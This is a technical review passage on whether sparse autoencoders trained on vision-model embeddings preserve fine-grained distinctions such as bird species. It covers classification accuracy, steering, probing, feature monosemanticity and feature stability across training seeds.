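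### Does splitting help with fine distinctions?

Splitting is useful because it can turn a small difference in the embedding into a large one in the code. The codes of two gull species are 1 apart in the dictionary with marks, the same as their embeddings, but 7.1 apart in the dictionary with one feature per species. A nearest-neighbour search on the code would then find gulls of the same species much more easily, and a sparse probe would need only one feature per species. The narrow features may also be easier to name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a language-model feature for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Chanin and colleagues consider splitting harmless as long as the narrower features are easy to identify.

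A larger SAE might not split gulls by species. Suppose each of three poses and each species adds its own vector to a gull's activation, with all the vectors perpendicular. The pose vectors are 3 apart and the species vectors are 1 apart. If the SAE can use only one active feature for the bird, representing its pose reduces the squared error by 4.5, while representing its species reduces it by 0.5. The first new features would then be "flying gull", "swimming gull" and "standing gull", none of which helps to identify the species. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a tree-shaped SAE, notes that splitting gets worse as SAEs grow, so a researcher who adds features to capture species may first get many more features for poses.

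Many of the extra features also contain little new information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) added features from larger language-model SAEs to smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, while others could only replace features the smaller SAE already had. According to Bussmann and colleagues, only a third of the features in that work were new when the dictionary doubled in size. The rest could still help with fine classes by representing known concepts with fewer active features.

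Splitting also hides what distinguishes one subclass from another. The "Herring Gull" feature can identify the bird, but its direction is 99% aligned with the shared gull part, and no separate feature represents the mark that sets the species apart. To find out whether the encoder relies on the beak or the legs, a researcher would have to compare the directions for whole species, which are only about 0.2 apart when each has length 1.

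A dictionary with one feature per species can also misidentify an unfamiliar species. If a fifth gull has a mark that the SAE never saw in training, a dictionary with a general gull feature represents it as a gull without a known mark. With one feature per species, the bird scores 4.95 on all four features. If TopK keeps only one of them, tiny differences in the weights or the photograph determine which, and the code describes the bird as a Herring, Ring-billed, California or Western Gull.

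## How much classification accuracy survives the sparse autoencoder?

The most direct test of whether an SAE keeps the differences between classes is to classify the same images with and without it. Some researchers give the classifier the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original embedding, and others train a new classifier on the sparse code.

### Replacing CLIP's embedding with its reconstruction

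Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 3,072 features on the unlabelled training images of each dataset. They then replaced the final [CLS] token of every test image with its reconstruction and let CLIP classify the image from the class names alone.

| Dataset | CLIP patch size | Active features | Original embedding | Reconstruction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 32 pixels | 64 | 51.8% | 48.1% | −3.7 |
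| CUB-200 | 16 pixels | 256 | 55.1% | 51.4% | −3.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 32 pixels | 64 | 56.6% | 36.3% | −20.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16 pixels | 256 | 61.1% | 54.8% | −6.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 pixels | 64 | 61.1% | 58.2% | −2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 pixels | 256 | 64.0% | 63.4% | −0.5 |

Tiny-ImageNet lost far more accuracy than CUB-200, although its 200 classes include animals, vehicles, food and furniture. This suggests that SAEs don't mainly lose fine distinctions, since CUB-200 should then have lost the most. Chatzoudis and colleagues don't explain the difference. The limit of 64 active features may have been too low for such varied photographs, since the loss shrank to 6.2 points with a limit of 256. But the encoder changed at the same time, and the same two changes made almost no difference on CUB-200.

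The amount of training data can't explain the result either. CUB-200 has only 5,994 training images, against 100,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. At 768 entries each, the CUB-200 embeddings contain about 4.6 million numbers, slightly fewer than the 4.7 million weights in the SAE. So little data should have made the accuracy loss on birds larger.

These numbers don't show that SAEs preserve fine distinctions, because losing a distinction that CLIP's text vectors never used wouldn't lower its accuracy. CLIP misclassified nearly half of the CUB-200 images even without an SAE. Suppose the text vectors for "Hairy Woodpecker" and "Downy Woodpecker" work so poorly as classifier weights that CLIP guesses at random between the two species. An SAE could then drop all information about the beak without changing CLIP's accuracy, while a linear probe's accuracy would fall from 99.4% to 50%.

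Zero-shot accuracy can also change when no information does. Chatzoudis and colleagues multiplied the active features by 1.5 before decoding, which adds nothing about the image. Accuracy rose in all six cases, by between 1.3 and 4.5 points, and on CIFAR-100 it ended up above that of the original embeddings. One likely reason is that the score of class $c$ is approximately

$$t_c^\top b_{\text{pre}} + \gamma\, t_c^\top(\hat{x} - b_{\text{pre}})$$

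where $t_c$ is the text vector and $\gamma$ the multiplier. The first term is the same for every image, so it gives some classes a permanent head start, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the head start matter less. Part of the loss in the table may therefore be a matter of balance between classes. A fair test of that would have to amplify the original embeddings in the same way.

### One SAE on several fine-grained datasets

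In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) tested a single SAE on many datasets. The SAE came from Prisma, an open-source toolkit for studying vision models, and was trained only on ImageNet. They again used its reconstructions for zero-shot classification with a CLIP model that has 32-pixel patches.

| Dataset | Original embedding | Reconstruction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
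| ImageNet | 68.8% | 67.5% | −1.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67.8% | 66.0% | −1.8 |
| Food-101 | 85.5% | 84.5% | −1.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 89.6% | 89.1% | −0.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 86.1% | 85.0% | −1.1 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 24.6% | 22.9% | −1.7 |
| Oxford Flowers | 73.3% | 69.5% | −3.8 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 points on the six datasets that Qin and colleagues class as fine-grained, and by 0.9 points on ImageNet and five variants of it. Much of this small difference comes from the flowers dataset. Without it, the fine-grained average falls to 1.2 points, though that still includes SUN397, whose classes are broad types of scene. Accuracy fell less on pet breeds and car models than on ImageNet's general classes.

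The SAE's training data fits the pattern at least as well. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, which cover many of the classes in Oxford Pets, but very few kinds of flower. Aircraft fit less well, because ImageNet has few aircraft classes and yet accuracy on aircraft fell by only 1.7 points. However, CLIP recognises so few aircraft variants from their names that this drop is 7% of its correct predictions.

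This SAE was also hardly sparse. It used about 916 active features per ImageNet image to reconstruct an embedding with 768 entries, so a mild loss of accuracy with this SAE doesn't imply a mild loss with only 64 active features.

Before SAEs became common in vision, researchers tried describing CLIP embeddings sparsely with a fixed vocabulary. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) used the text vectors of 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases as decoder directions. For each image, an optimiser searches for a few terms whose vectors, added together with positive weights, point in nearly the same direction as the embedding. They recommend 10 to 30 terms per image.

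SpLiCE's features have names from the start, but the vocabulary limits what they can distinguish. Bhalla and colleagues removed phrases so that no two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which could remove one of two similar-looking species even if both names were common enough to include. They report zero-shot accuracy close to CLIP's, although the reconstructions had a rather low cosine similarity to the original embeddings. They attribute this to SpLiCE keeping the semantic part of the embedding and losing the rest. The lost part could easily include details that no caption mentions, such as beak length. When Chatzoudis and colleagues ran SpLiCE on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 5.5 and 5.7 points on the two encoders, more than with their own SAEs.

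### Adding the reconstruction to the embedding

Chatzoudis and colleagues got better results by keeping the original embedding and using the SAE only to adjust it. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), multiplies the active features by $\gamma$, decodes them, subtracts the ordinary reconstruction and adds $\lambda$ times the difference to the embedding. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to

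$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\,(\hat{x} - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$$

after which they restore the embedding's original length. The best settings on CIFAR-100 were $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 2.1$, so $\alpha$ was 1.05.

Before that last rescaling, distances from the average are 2.05 times their original size along directions the SAE reconstructs perfectly and unchanged along directions it drops. If the SAE dropped the beak direction, Hairy and Downy Woodpeckers would therefore still be 1 apart along it, compared with 0 in the plain reconstruction.

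VS2 improved accuracy by 3.5 and 4.1 points on CIFAR-100, 1.5 and 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet, and 0.9 and 1.1 on CUB-200. The 0.9-point gain means about 54 more of the 5,794 bird images in the CUB-200 test set were classified correctly. On a larger CLIP model, the gain was largest on CUB-200, at 1.8 points, compared with 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, so the gain isn't consistently smallest for birds.

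These gains are weak evidence that sparse codes contain the differences between species. If the SAE reconstructed perfectly, the formula would become $x + \alpha(x - b_{\text{pre}})$, which anyone could compute from the average embedding without an SAE. Chatzoudis and colleagues derive this connection and describe VS2 as moving each image away from the average. Their comparisons don't include the version without an SAE, so the sparse features' contribution is unknown.

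The choice of SAE made little difference to accuracy. On CIFAR-100, 13 SAEs with dictionaries 4 to 16 times the size of the embedding and 64 to 512 active features all gave accuracies between 64.1% and 64.6%. However, the steering vectors from different SAEs had cosine similarities as low as 0.14. If the SAEs had all reconstructed well, these vectors should have been nearly parallel.

### An SAE with few birds in its training data

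Chatzoudis and colleagues also steered CLIP with the SAE they had trained jointly on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200. This SAE had an FVU of 1.93 on birds. They applied it to these three datasets and to six that were not in its training data. The last column of the table gives the share of images whose reconstruction error was below the threshold based on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset | CLIP alone | VS2, SAE trained on this dataset | VS2, shared SAE | Images below the threshold |
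|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 98.6% |
| CUB-200 | 51.8% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 0.6% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 24.9% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 0.1% |
| Oxford Flowers | 63.7% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 22.7% |
| Food-101 | 80.7% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 0.9% |
| Caltech-101 | 78.5% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 23.8% |
| SUN | 51.8% | 54.8% | 45.8% | 7.0% |
| EuroSAT | 31.6% | 34.7% | 30.8% | 85.5% |

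The bird and aircraft datasets, each made up of similar classes, did badly. But birds were only about 4% of the SAE's training images, and no dataset of aircraft variants was included. SUN, which has broad scene categories, lost 6.0 points, almost as many as aircraft (6.3), while flowers, which are fine-grained, gained slightly. An SAE trained on aircraft raised accuracy to 27.7%, so the similarity of the classes isn't enough to make steering fail.

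Chatzoudis and colleagues propose using the error threshold to skip steering and keep the original embedding when an image's FVU is too high. This reduced the loss of accuracy, bringing aircraft back to 24.9% and birds to 51.8%, mainly because it switched steering off for more than 99% of those images.

The threshold is a rough guide to which images steering will harm. Nearly all food photographs exceeded it, yet steering them all raised accuracy slightly. Most satellite images in EuroSAT fell below it, and steering them all lowered accuracy. Steering only the 54% of EuroSAT images selected by a stricter threshold gave 30.4% accuracy, which was worse than steering all of them.

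### Does the oracle experiment show that the right features exist?

In a further experiment, VS2++, Chatzoudis and colleagues tested how much accuracy better-chosen features could add. For each test image, they used DINOv2 to retrieve the 50 most similar training images and split these into a positive and a negative group. They averaged the sparse codes in each group, decoded the difference between the two averages, and added the result to the test image's embedding. In the "oracle" version, they split the retrieved images using their true labels.

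Accuracy rose by about 21 points on CIFAR-100 and by 7.1 and 6.9 points on CUB-200. The researchers conclude that the codes contain useful features and that the hard part is selecting them, because features that matter for reconstruction don't necessarily matter for classification.

The mismatch can occur in principle, as the example with the beak and the background feature showed. The experiment is weaker evidence for it, because a version without an SAE, which adds the difference between the two groups' average CLIP embeddings, did about as well.

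| Method, with true labels of the retrieved images | CUB-200, 32-pixel patches | CUB-200, 16-pixel patches | Tiny-ImageNet, 32-pixel patches | Tiny-ImageNet, 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between embeddings | 56.4% | 61.5% | 80.4% | 84.1% |
| Difference between sparse codes | 58.8% | 61.9% | 73.3% | 81.6% |

Since the decoder is linear, decoding the difference between two average codes gives the difference between two average reconstructions. The two methods therefore differ only in scale and in the residual. VS2++ doesn't pick out individual features, and most of its gain must come from the labels and from DINOv2's ability to find similar birds.

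On Tiny-ImageNet, leaving out the residual lowered accuracy by 7.1 and 2.5 points, which agrees with the large losses from plain reconstruction. On CUB-200, leaving it out helped slightly, and it helped more when CLIP's own predictions replaced the true labels. Accuracy was then 52.8% and 57.0% with sparse codes, compared with 47.9% and 54.0% with embeddings. This is better evidence for the SAE than the oracle result, because it seems that when the groups were unreliable, the residual did more to hurt classification with CLIP's text vectors than to help it, at least for birds.

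Chatzoudis and colleagues also report 91.0% on CUB-200 from "oracle prototypes". They averaged the codes of the ten images of each species that CLIP classified most confidently, then pushed each test image towards the prototype of its true species. This method needs the correct answer for every test image, so the 91.0% doesn't measure classification accuracy. It implies that the average codes of most species differ in a way that CLIP can detect with its text vectors, because adding a prototype couldn't help CLIP choose between two species whose prototypes were identical. But averaging ten images removes most of the variation within a species, and whether a single photograph can be identified depends on that variation.

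### Probes on the sparse code

Probes avoid the problem of bad text vectors because they learn their own weights. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* compares probes on embeddings and on sparse codes for three encoders, using the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet. One of the encoders is from BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model. These are the results for TopK SAEs with four times as many features as the embedding has entries:

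| Encoder | Embedding | Code, k = 10 | Code, k = 32 | Code, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 93.1% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| CLIP | 89.8% | 69.0% | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 96.5% | 90.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |

The study trained 54 SAEs, using TopK or BatchTopK and three dictionary sizes. None of their codes matched the embedding's classification accuracy, but the best came within 0.7 points for DINOv3, 1.6 for CLIP and 1.0 for BLIP-2. Accuracy improved with more active features in nearly every case. Larger dictionaries made no consistent difference.

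Reconstruction error predicted these losses poorly. With 10 active features, the SAEs in the table had almost the same FVU for DINOv3 and CLIP (0.30 and 0.29), but the probe lost 2.8 points of accuracy with DINOv3 and 20.9 with CLIP.

Some of the loss may come from the probes, which all had the same penalty and stopped after at most 25 rounds of optimisation. The study also divided each feature by its standard deviation, which magnifies rare features. If a feature is 1 on one image in a thousand and 0 otherwise, this scaling turns the 1 into about 32, so a badly estimated weight on that feature can change the prediction.

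Olson and colleagues' ImageNet probes did better on the SAE codes of CLIP and DINOv2 than on the embeddings. Their ReLU SAEs used a mild sparsity penalty and had eight times as many features as the embeddings had entries. When they raised the penalty, CLIP's accuracy fell while DINOv2's held up well. In both studies, strict sparsity reduced CLIP's accuracy more than the DINO encoder's.

The loss happens when ReLU sets the encoder's negative weighted sums to zero. When the probe received the sums before ReLU, even SAEs with a strict sparsity penalty gave high accuracy. This is expected, because the encoder computes at least eight sums for every embedding entry, and a linear map of that kind normally loses no information.

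Olson and colleagues' results are mixed on whether SAE features improve generalisation to new kinds of images, although they describe the features as doing so. DINOv2's codes gained 3.6 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, but lost 8.8 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures. CLIP's codes lost accuracy on both. An advantage on familiar photographs may therefore disappear when the style changes.

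### Better reconstruction, worse single features

Valentin and colleagues compared their SAE's dictionary with one of the same size from DB-KSVD, which alternates between finding the best sparse codes for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary for those codes. The table shows how accurately a single feature distinguishes an ImageNet class from all the others.

| Encoder | Active features | FVU, SAE | FVU, DB-KSVD | One feature, SAE | One feature, DB-KSVD |
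|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 16 | 0.251 | 0.199 | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| DINOv2 Small | 64 | 0.134 | 0.058 | 92.4% | 86.1% |
| DINOv2 Base | 16 | 0.253 | 0.235 | 92.4% | 84.6% |
| DINOv2 Base | 64 | 0.167 | 0.126 | 94.2% | 92.6% |

Although DB-KSVD always reconstructed better, its individual features were always worse at classification. The result was the same with 32 active features. A method can therefore have a lower FVU but less useful individual features, even with the same encoder, images and number of active features.

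There are a few possible reasons for the gap between DB-KSVD and the SAE. About half of DB-KSVD's active values were negative, compared with 5% of the SAE's, so one DB-KSVD feature could represent two unrelated things with opposite signs. On language models, DB-KSVD's dictionaries also contained many nearly parallel directions, which could spread a class over several features. The gap narrowed when the classifier could use five features.

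Valentin and colleagues used matching pursuit with both dictionaries so that they compared only the dictionaries. Matching pursuit picks one feature at a time to fit whatever the previous ones left over, and an SAE's own encoder may do worse. They didn't test the original embeddings, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost in going from the embedding to one feature. As explained earlier, a feature for dogs in general would do well on this test for every breed.

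Work on language models gives little reason to expect an advantage from sparse codes. According to Qin and colleagues' summary, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that probes on sparse features had no consistent advantage over probes on the original vectors. Consistent with this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' text classifiers lost about one point on TopK codes.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

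None of these studies varied class similarity while holding everything else constant. They also did not train probes on both the codes and the embeddings of CUB-200, NABirds, iNaturalist, Stanford Cars or FGVC-Aircraft, so the evidence about fine-grained datasets comes from zero-shot classification.

| Study | Active features | Features in total | SAE's training images | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
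| Chatzoudis and colleagues | 64 or 256 | 3,072 | Training images of each dataset, or three datasets together | Zero-shot, including birds and aircraft |
| Qin and colleagues | About 916, or 2.8% | Not fixed by the comparison | ImageNet | Zero-shot, including cars, aircraft, pets and flowers |
| *Measuring Monosemanticity* | 10, 32 or 64 | 2, 4 or 8 times the embedding | Mini-ImageNet | Probe on the whole code, general classes |
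| Olson and colleagues | Varies with the penalty | 8 times the embedding | ImageNet | Probe on the whole code, general classes |
| Valentin and colleagues | 16, 32 or 64 | 4,096 | ImageNet | One to five features, each class against the rest |

A fair comparison would use the same encoder, layer, SAE and number of active features for similar and dissimilar classes. The two groups should also match in number of classes and in images per class, both in the SAE's training set and in the probe's. The SAE probe and the baseline probe should start from the same version of the embedding, which they didn't in *Concepts from Representations*, and each should have its penalty tuned separately.

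Accuracy would be a misleading measure of whether an SAE loses fine differences in particular. Suppose an SAE adds random error that halves d′ for every pair of classes. For a pair of lookalikes, d′ falls from 5 to 2.5 and the error rate rises from 0.6% to 10.6%. For two very different classes, d′ falls from 10 to 5 and the error rate rises from almost zero to 0.6%. Accuracy falls by about 10 percentage points for the lookalikes and by less than one for the others, although d′ halves for both. Researchers would have to calculate the ratio of d′ after the SAE to d′ before it, and compare that ratio between similar and dissimilar pairs.

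iNaturalist has enough species for such an experiment. A researcher could choose species with equally many photographs, train one SAE on all of them, and measure this ratio for pairs from the same genus, from the same family and from different orders. Photographs of close relatives might also share more background, since the animals often live in similar places, so the pairs should be matched for habitat too. It would be worth repeating the test with both CLIP and a DINO encoder, because the same FVU cost their probes such different amounts of accuracy on Mini-ImageNet.

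## Do single sparse features respond to one species or one distinguishing mark?

In 2024, one of the first people to train an SAE on a vision transformer wrote in a reply to readers' comments that its dog features mixed many breeds in their most strongly activating images. This suggested that the features didn't separate breeds well. The SAE was trained on the [CLS] token from a late layer of CLIP, using about a million ImageNet photographs. It had 26 active features per image on average and explained 86% of the variance.

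The remark was based on label entropy, which measures how widely a feature's images are spread over the classes. If a share $p_c$ of the images belongs to class $c$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

If a feature's 16 strongest images are all Border Terriers, $H = 0$. If they show eight breeds, with two images each, every $p_c$ is 1/8 and $H = 3$.

The researcher reported that dog features had much higher entropy than features for other classes, but gave no figures in the reply. The comparison is also skewed, because entropy depends on how finely ImageNet divides a category. A feature that is equally active on all 118 dog breeds has an entropy of 6.9 bits over all its images. A feature active only on whales can't exceed 1 bit, because ImageNet has only two whale classes. An SAE with general features for every kind of animal would therefore have its highest entropies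 on dogs, even if breeds were no harder to separate than whales.

If the features did mix breeds, CLIP is probably not the cause. The CLIP model that Qin and colleagues tested classified 89.6% of the Oxford Pets photographs correctly from breed names alone, although that test has fewer breeds than ImageNet. Training the SAE only on ImageNet, which the researcher blamed for many of its flaws, explains little here, because more than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dogs and few general datasets would do more to make an SAE learn breeds.

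The SAE itself is a more likely cause. Most of its roughly 65,000 features fired very rarely and on apparently random images, and their encoder directions were so similar that the researcher counted them as a single feature. This left far fewer features for 118 breeds and everything else in ImageNet. Probes for breeds on both the embeddings and the sparse code would have helped decide between these explanations.

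Even this SAE had a feature that activated most strongly on images of Border Terriers. The observation is now mostly of historical interest, because later training methods leave far fewer features unused. For example, Olson and colleagues' SAE on DINOv2 had features active on exactly one ImageNet class.

### Similar images and the tree of life

Label entropy requires labelled images. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, instead measure how similar a feature's images are to each other. Their monosemanticity score is a weighted average over pairs of images:

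$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between a second, smaller CLIP model's embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. The formula in the first version of the paper divides by the number of pairs rather than the total weight. With that formula, a feature active on few images could never score close to 1, but some in the paper do, so the calculation presumably used the total weight.

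The SAEs were trained on the [CLS] tokens of a large CLIP model, with about 20 active features per image. In the middle of the network, CLIP's own neurons scored between 0.47 and 0.50. When the SAE had 64 times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, its features scored between 0.20 and 1.00. One feature that scored 0.9 was active on close-ups of koalas. The improvement didn't depend on having more features, since about 90% of the features in an SAE no wider than the embedding scored higher than the original neurons.

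A feature can score high without being specific to one species. Suppose the second encoder gives two gull photographs a cosine similarity of 1 if they show the same species and 0.98 if they show different species. A feature for Herring Gulls alone would score 1, and one equally active on all four gull species would score 0.985. In real photographs, differences in pose would easily hide this gap. A feature for yellow legs might score much lower than either, because it would be active on many kinds of birds that otherwise look different.

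Pach and colleagues also report that the features of Matryoshka SAEs align with the iNaturalist taxonomy. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each embedding several times, first from a small group of features and then from larger groups that include the first. In their version, the smallest group has a sixteenth of all the features. These features have to be useful for many images, so they tend to be general, while features added in larger groups can be more specific.

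This order could match the upper levels of the taxonomy, such as birds and plants, even if no feature is specific to one species. An SAE with eight features for each of CLIP's 1,024 embedding dimensions has only 8,192 features, too few for each of the 10,000 species to have its own, even if it had no general features.

One way to measure how far down the taxonomy a feature matches is to find the smallest taxonomic group that contains all of its strongest images. If those are 16 images of Herring Gulls, the group is the species. If they show both Herring and Western Gulls, it is the genus, and adding a single puffin makes it the order. The average level across many features could move steadily closer to species from one Matryoshka group to the next and still get no further than family.

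### Body parts of fish

A feature may also represent part of an animal. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv3's patch tokens from about 56,300 fish photographs, without information about where the body parts were. They tested the SAEs on about 4,600 other photographs in which ten parts, such as the head, the eye and the dorsal fin, were outlined. For each part, they fitted a separate classifier to each of the 16,384 features and kept the feature with the lowest loss on training images.

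They then ranked the patches of the validation images by that feature. Average precision is high if the patches that show the part come first. The mean average precision over the ten parts was 0.61, and nine of the parts had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3. On average, about 93% of the 16 patches that activated a feature most strongly showed the same part.

Stevens and colleagues compared SAEs with other label-free methods only on ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes with 150 labelled classes, such as beds and people. The other methods were PCA and k-means, which clusters patches with similar embeddings. The last column gives the share of classes for which some feature, component or cluster had an average precision of at least 0.3.

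| Method | Active features | FVU | Mean average precision | Purity of the top 16 patches | Classes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.619 | 0.031 | 79.5% | 2.6% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.352 | 0.093 | 61.2% | 7.9% |
| ReLU SAE | 64.1 | 0.460 | 0.313 | 74.8% | 41.7% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 0.702 | 0.319 | 80.8% | 45.0% |

The Matryoshka SAE had the worst reconstruction, with 70% of the variance unexplained, but its features matched the labelled classes best. K-means had low average precision partly because it used 16,384 clusters for 150 classes. The clusters' purity indicates that most contained patches of one class, but each could cover only a small part of that class. K-means might have done better with fewer clusters.

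On the fish, average precision was higher for parts that covered many patches than for rare ones, which puts a small mark found on only a few species at a disadvantage. The labels also helped to choose the best feature for each part, so the results show that an SAE trained without labels can contain a feature for the dorsal fin, but not that a biologist without labels would find it among 16,384 others.

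### A feature for beaks is not a feature for long beaks

A species, a body part and the state of a body part are three different things for a feature to represent:

| Feature for | Active on | Inactive on |
|---|---|---|
| A species | Hairy Woodpeckers in any pose | Downy Woodpeckers and all other birds |
| A body part | Beaks of any length | Everything else |
| The state of a part | Long beaks on any species | Short beaks and everything else |

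A perfect beak feature has an average precision of 1 for beaks, but it is active on the beaks of both woodpeckers, so knowing whether it is active doesn't help tell them apart. The features for fish parts have the same limitation, since most fish have a head, an eye and a dorsal fin. These features are good evidence that an SAE can locate a part, but not that it represents how the part differs between species.

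The test that Stevens and colleagues used would tend not to select features for the state of a part. If half of the beaks in a dataset are long, a long-beak feature misses the other half, so the test selects a general beak feature, which has a lower loss. Their SAEs may well contain separate features for forked and rounded tail fins, but scores for finding body parts can't show whether they do.

To look for features that respond to a single mark, such as a long beak, a researcher would use only patches that show a beak and test whether a feature separates long beaks from short ones. The part locations and attributes in CUB-200 would make this possible. The test should cover several species for each beak length, because a feature that is active on the beaks of Hairy Woodpeckers but not on the long beaks of other birds is a species feature, even though it is located at the beak.

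Part features can still help measure some states, such as beak length. A feature on patch tokens produces a map of where it is active, and a longer beak may cover more patches. With the 16-pixel patches in the fish study, counting active patches works only for large differences, since a 12-pixel beak and a 20-pixel beak could each touch two patches. The count also doesn't reveal the part's colour.

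### Insect traits

To get closer to distinguishing marks, Pahuja and colleagues selected features by comparing each species with its genus. Their SAE had 24,576 features and was trained on DINOv2 embeddings of the images in BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect specimens. For each species, they counted how often each feature was strongly active and divided by the total count for all features. They did the same for the genus and kept a feature if its share was above a minimum in both and higher in the species than in the genus. A vision-language model then described the regions where the selected features were active.

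The rule is much weaker than the stated aim of finding features that are strong in one species and almost inactive in its close relatives. With the 0.3% minimum used for the main comparison, a feature with a share of 1.1% in the species and 1.0% in the genus passes, even though it could be active on nearly every member of the genus.

The two features that the paper illustrates respond to body parts, namely wings and antennae. The descriptions name the state of a part, which can be accurate without distinguishing species. For two spiders from different genera, *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola*, the method produced the same description of the legs, "Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented".

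In each setting, three experts, all among the paper's authors, rated 30 randomly chosen descriptions from 1 to 5. The average was 3.15 when the language model saw three whole images and 3.91 when boxes marked the regions the SAE selected. The rubric awards a 5 if the description identifies the right body part and every trait is visibly correct, whether or not other species share those traits. The ratings therefore support the claim that the SAE helps locate parts, but they don't test whether the descriptions are distinctive.

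The benefit also depended on the language model. In another comparison, with a stricter minimum share, the SAE raised the average rating from 3.15 to 3.58 with a 72-billion-parameter model, but only from 2.85 to 2.90 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The SAE in the main comparison was hardly sparse, with about 690 active features for an embedding of 768 numbers.

Pahuja and colleagues also fine-tuned BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP 2, on their images and descriptions. Its zero-shot accuracy on photographs of wild insects rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. But fine-tuning on the same dataset with only species names gave 39.6%, so the trait descriptions added 0.3 points at most. Fine-tuning BioCLIP 2 on the images and descriptions raised its accuracy from 55.3% to 56.2%, but there was no comparison with species names alone.

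### Convincing examples can be accidents

Researchers picked the features for koalas, Border Terriers and insect wings from thousands, and among that many, an impressive one can occur by chance. Suppose an SAE has 24,576 features, each with an independent 50% chance of being active on any photograph. With five photographs each of two species, about 48 features would separate the species perfectly. With ten photographs of each, the expected number falls to 0.05. Real features are usually active on far fewer images, so the numbers would differ, but a few photographs are weak evidence either way.

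A fair test selects features by a fixed rule on one set of photographs, tests them on another, and reports how often they work across all species. The fish study nearly does this for body parts. Valentin and colleagues did it for ImageNet classes using one-feature classifiers, but they only tested each class against all the others together. None of these studies reports how accurately a single feature separates two species of the same genus.

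### Training again with another random seed

A feature can pass a fair test and still appear in only one training run. SAEs start from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same embeddings can learn different features. Researchers usually compare them by pairing features one to one so that the decoder directions in each pair are as similar as possible. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, published in 2026, counts a feature as shared only if pairing by encoder directions gives it the same partner and the cosine similarities of the pair's encoder and decoder directions both exceed 0.7.

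*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds for an SAE with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability fell as more features were active. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256.

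Features for similar species need a stricter comparison, because a cosine threshold of 0.7 would match a Herring Gull feature with a Western Gull feature.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a test that would reject this match. Li removed one feature's contribution from every token, ran the remaining layers of the encoder and recorded how the output changed. He then did the same with the matched feature from another SAE. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. If the test is applied directly at the SAE's layer, the error is

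$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of the two features' activations over all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. If the Herring and Western Gull features are equally strong but never active on the same token, $\rho$ is 0 and the error is 2, eight times the limit.

In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs and sampled 640 features from them:

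| Encoder and layer | Total features | Active features per token | Matched pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No feature passed when its partner came from an SAE with random decoder directions, so the test isn't trivial to pass. In a preliminary experiment with 6,144 features on layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of the pairs passed, compared with 70% for the SAEs half that size. A larger SAE has more features available to represent separate species, but fewer of them may reappear after retraining. All of these SAEs learned from only 4,000 everyday photographs, and more training data might have made them more stable. Li also wanted to know whether matching features keep the same name, but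 the available object labels covered too few features to tell.

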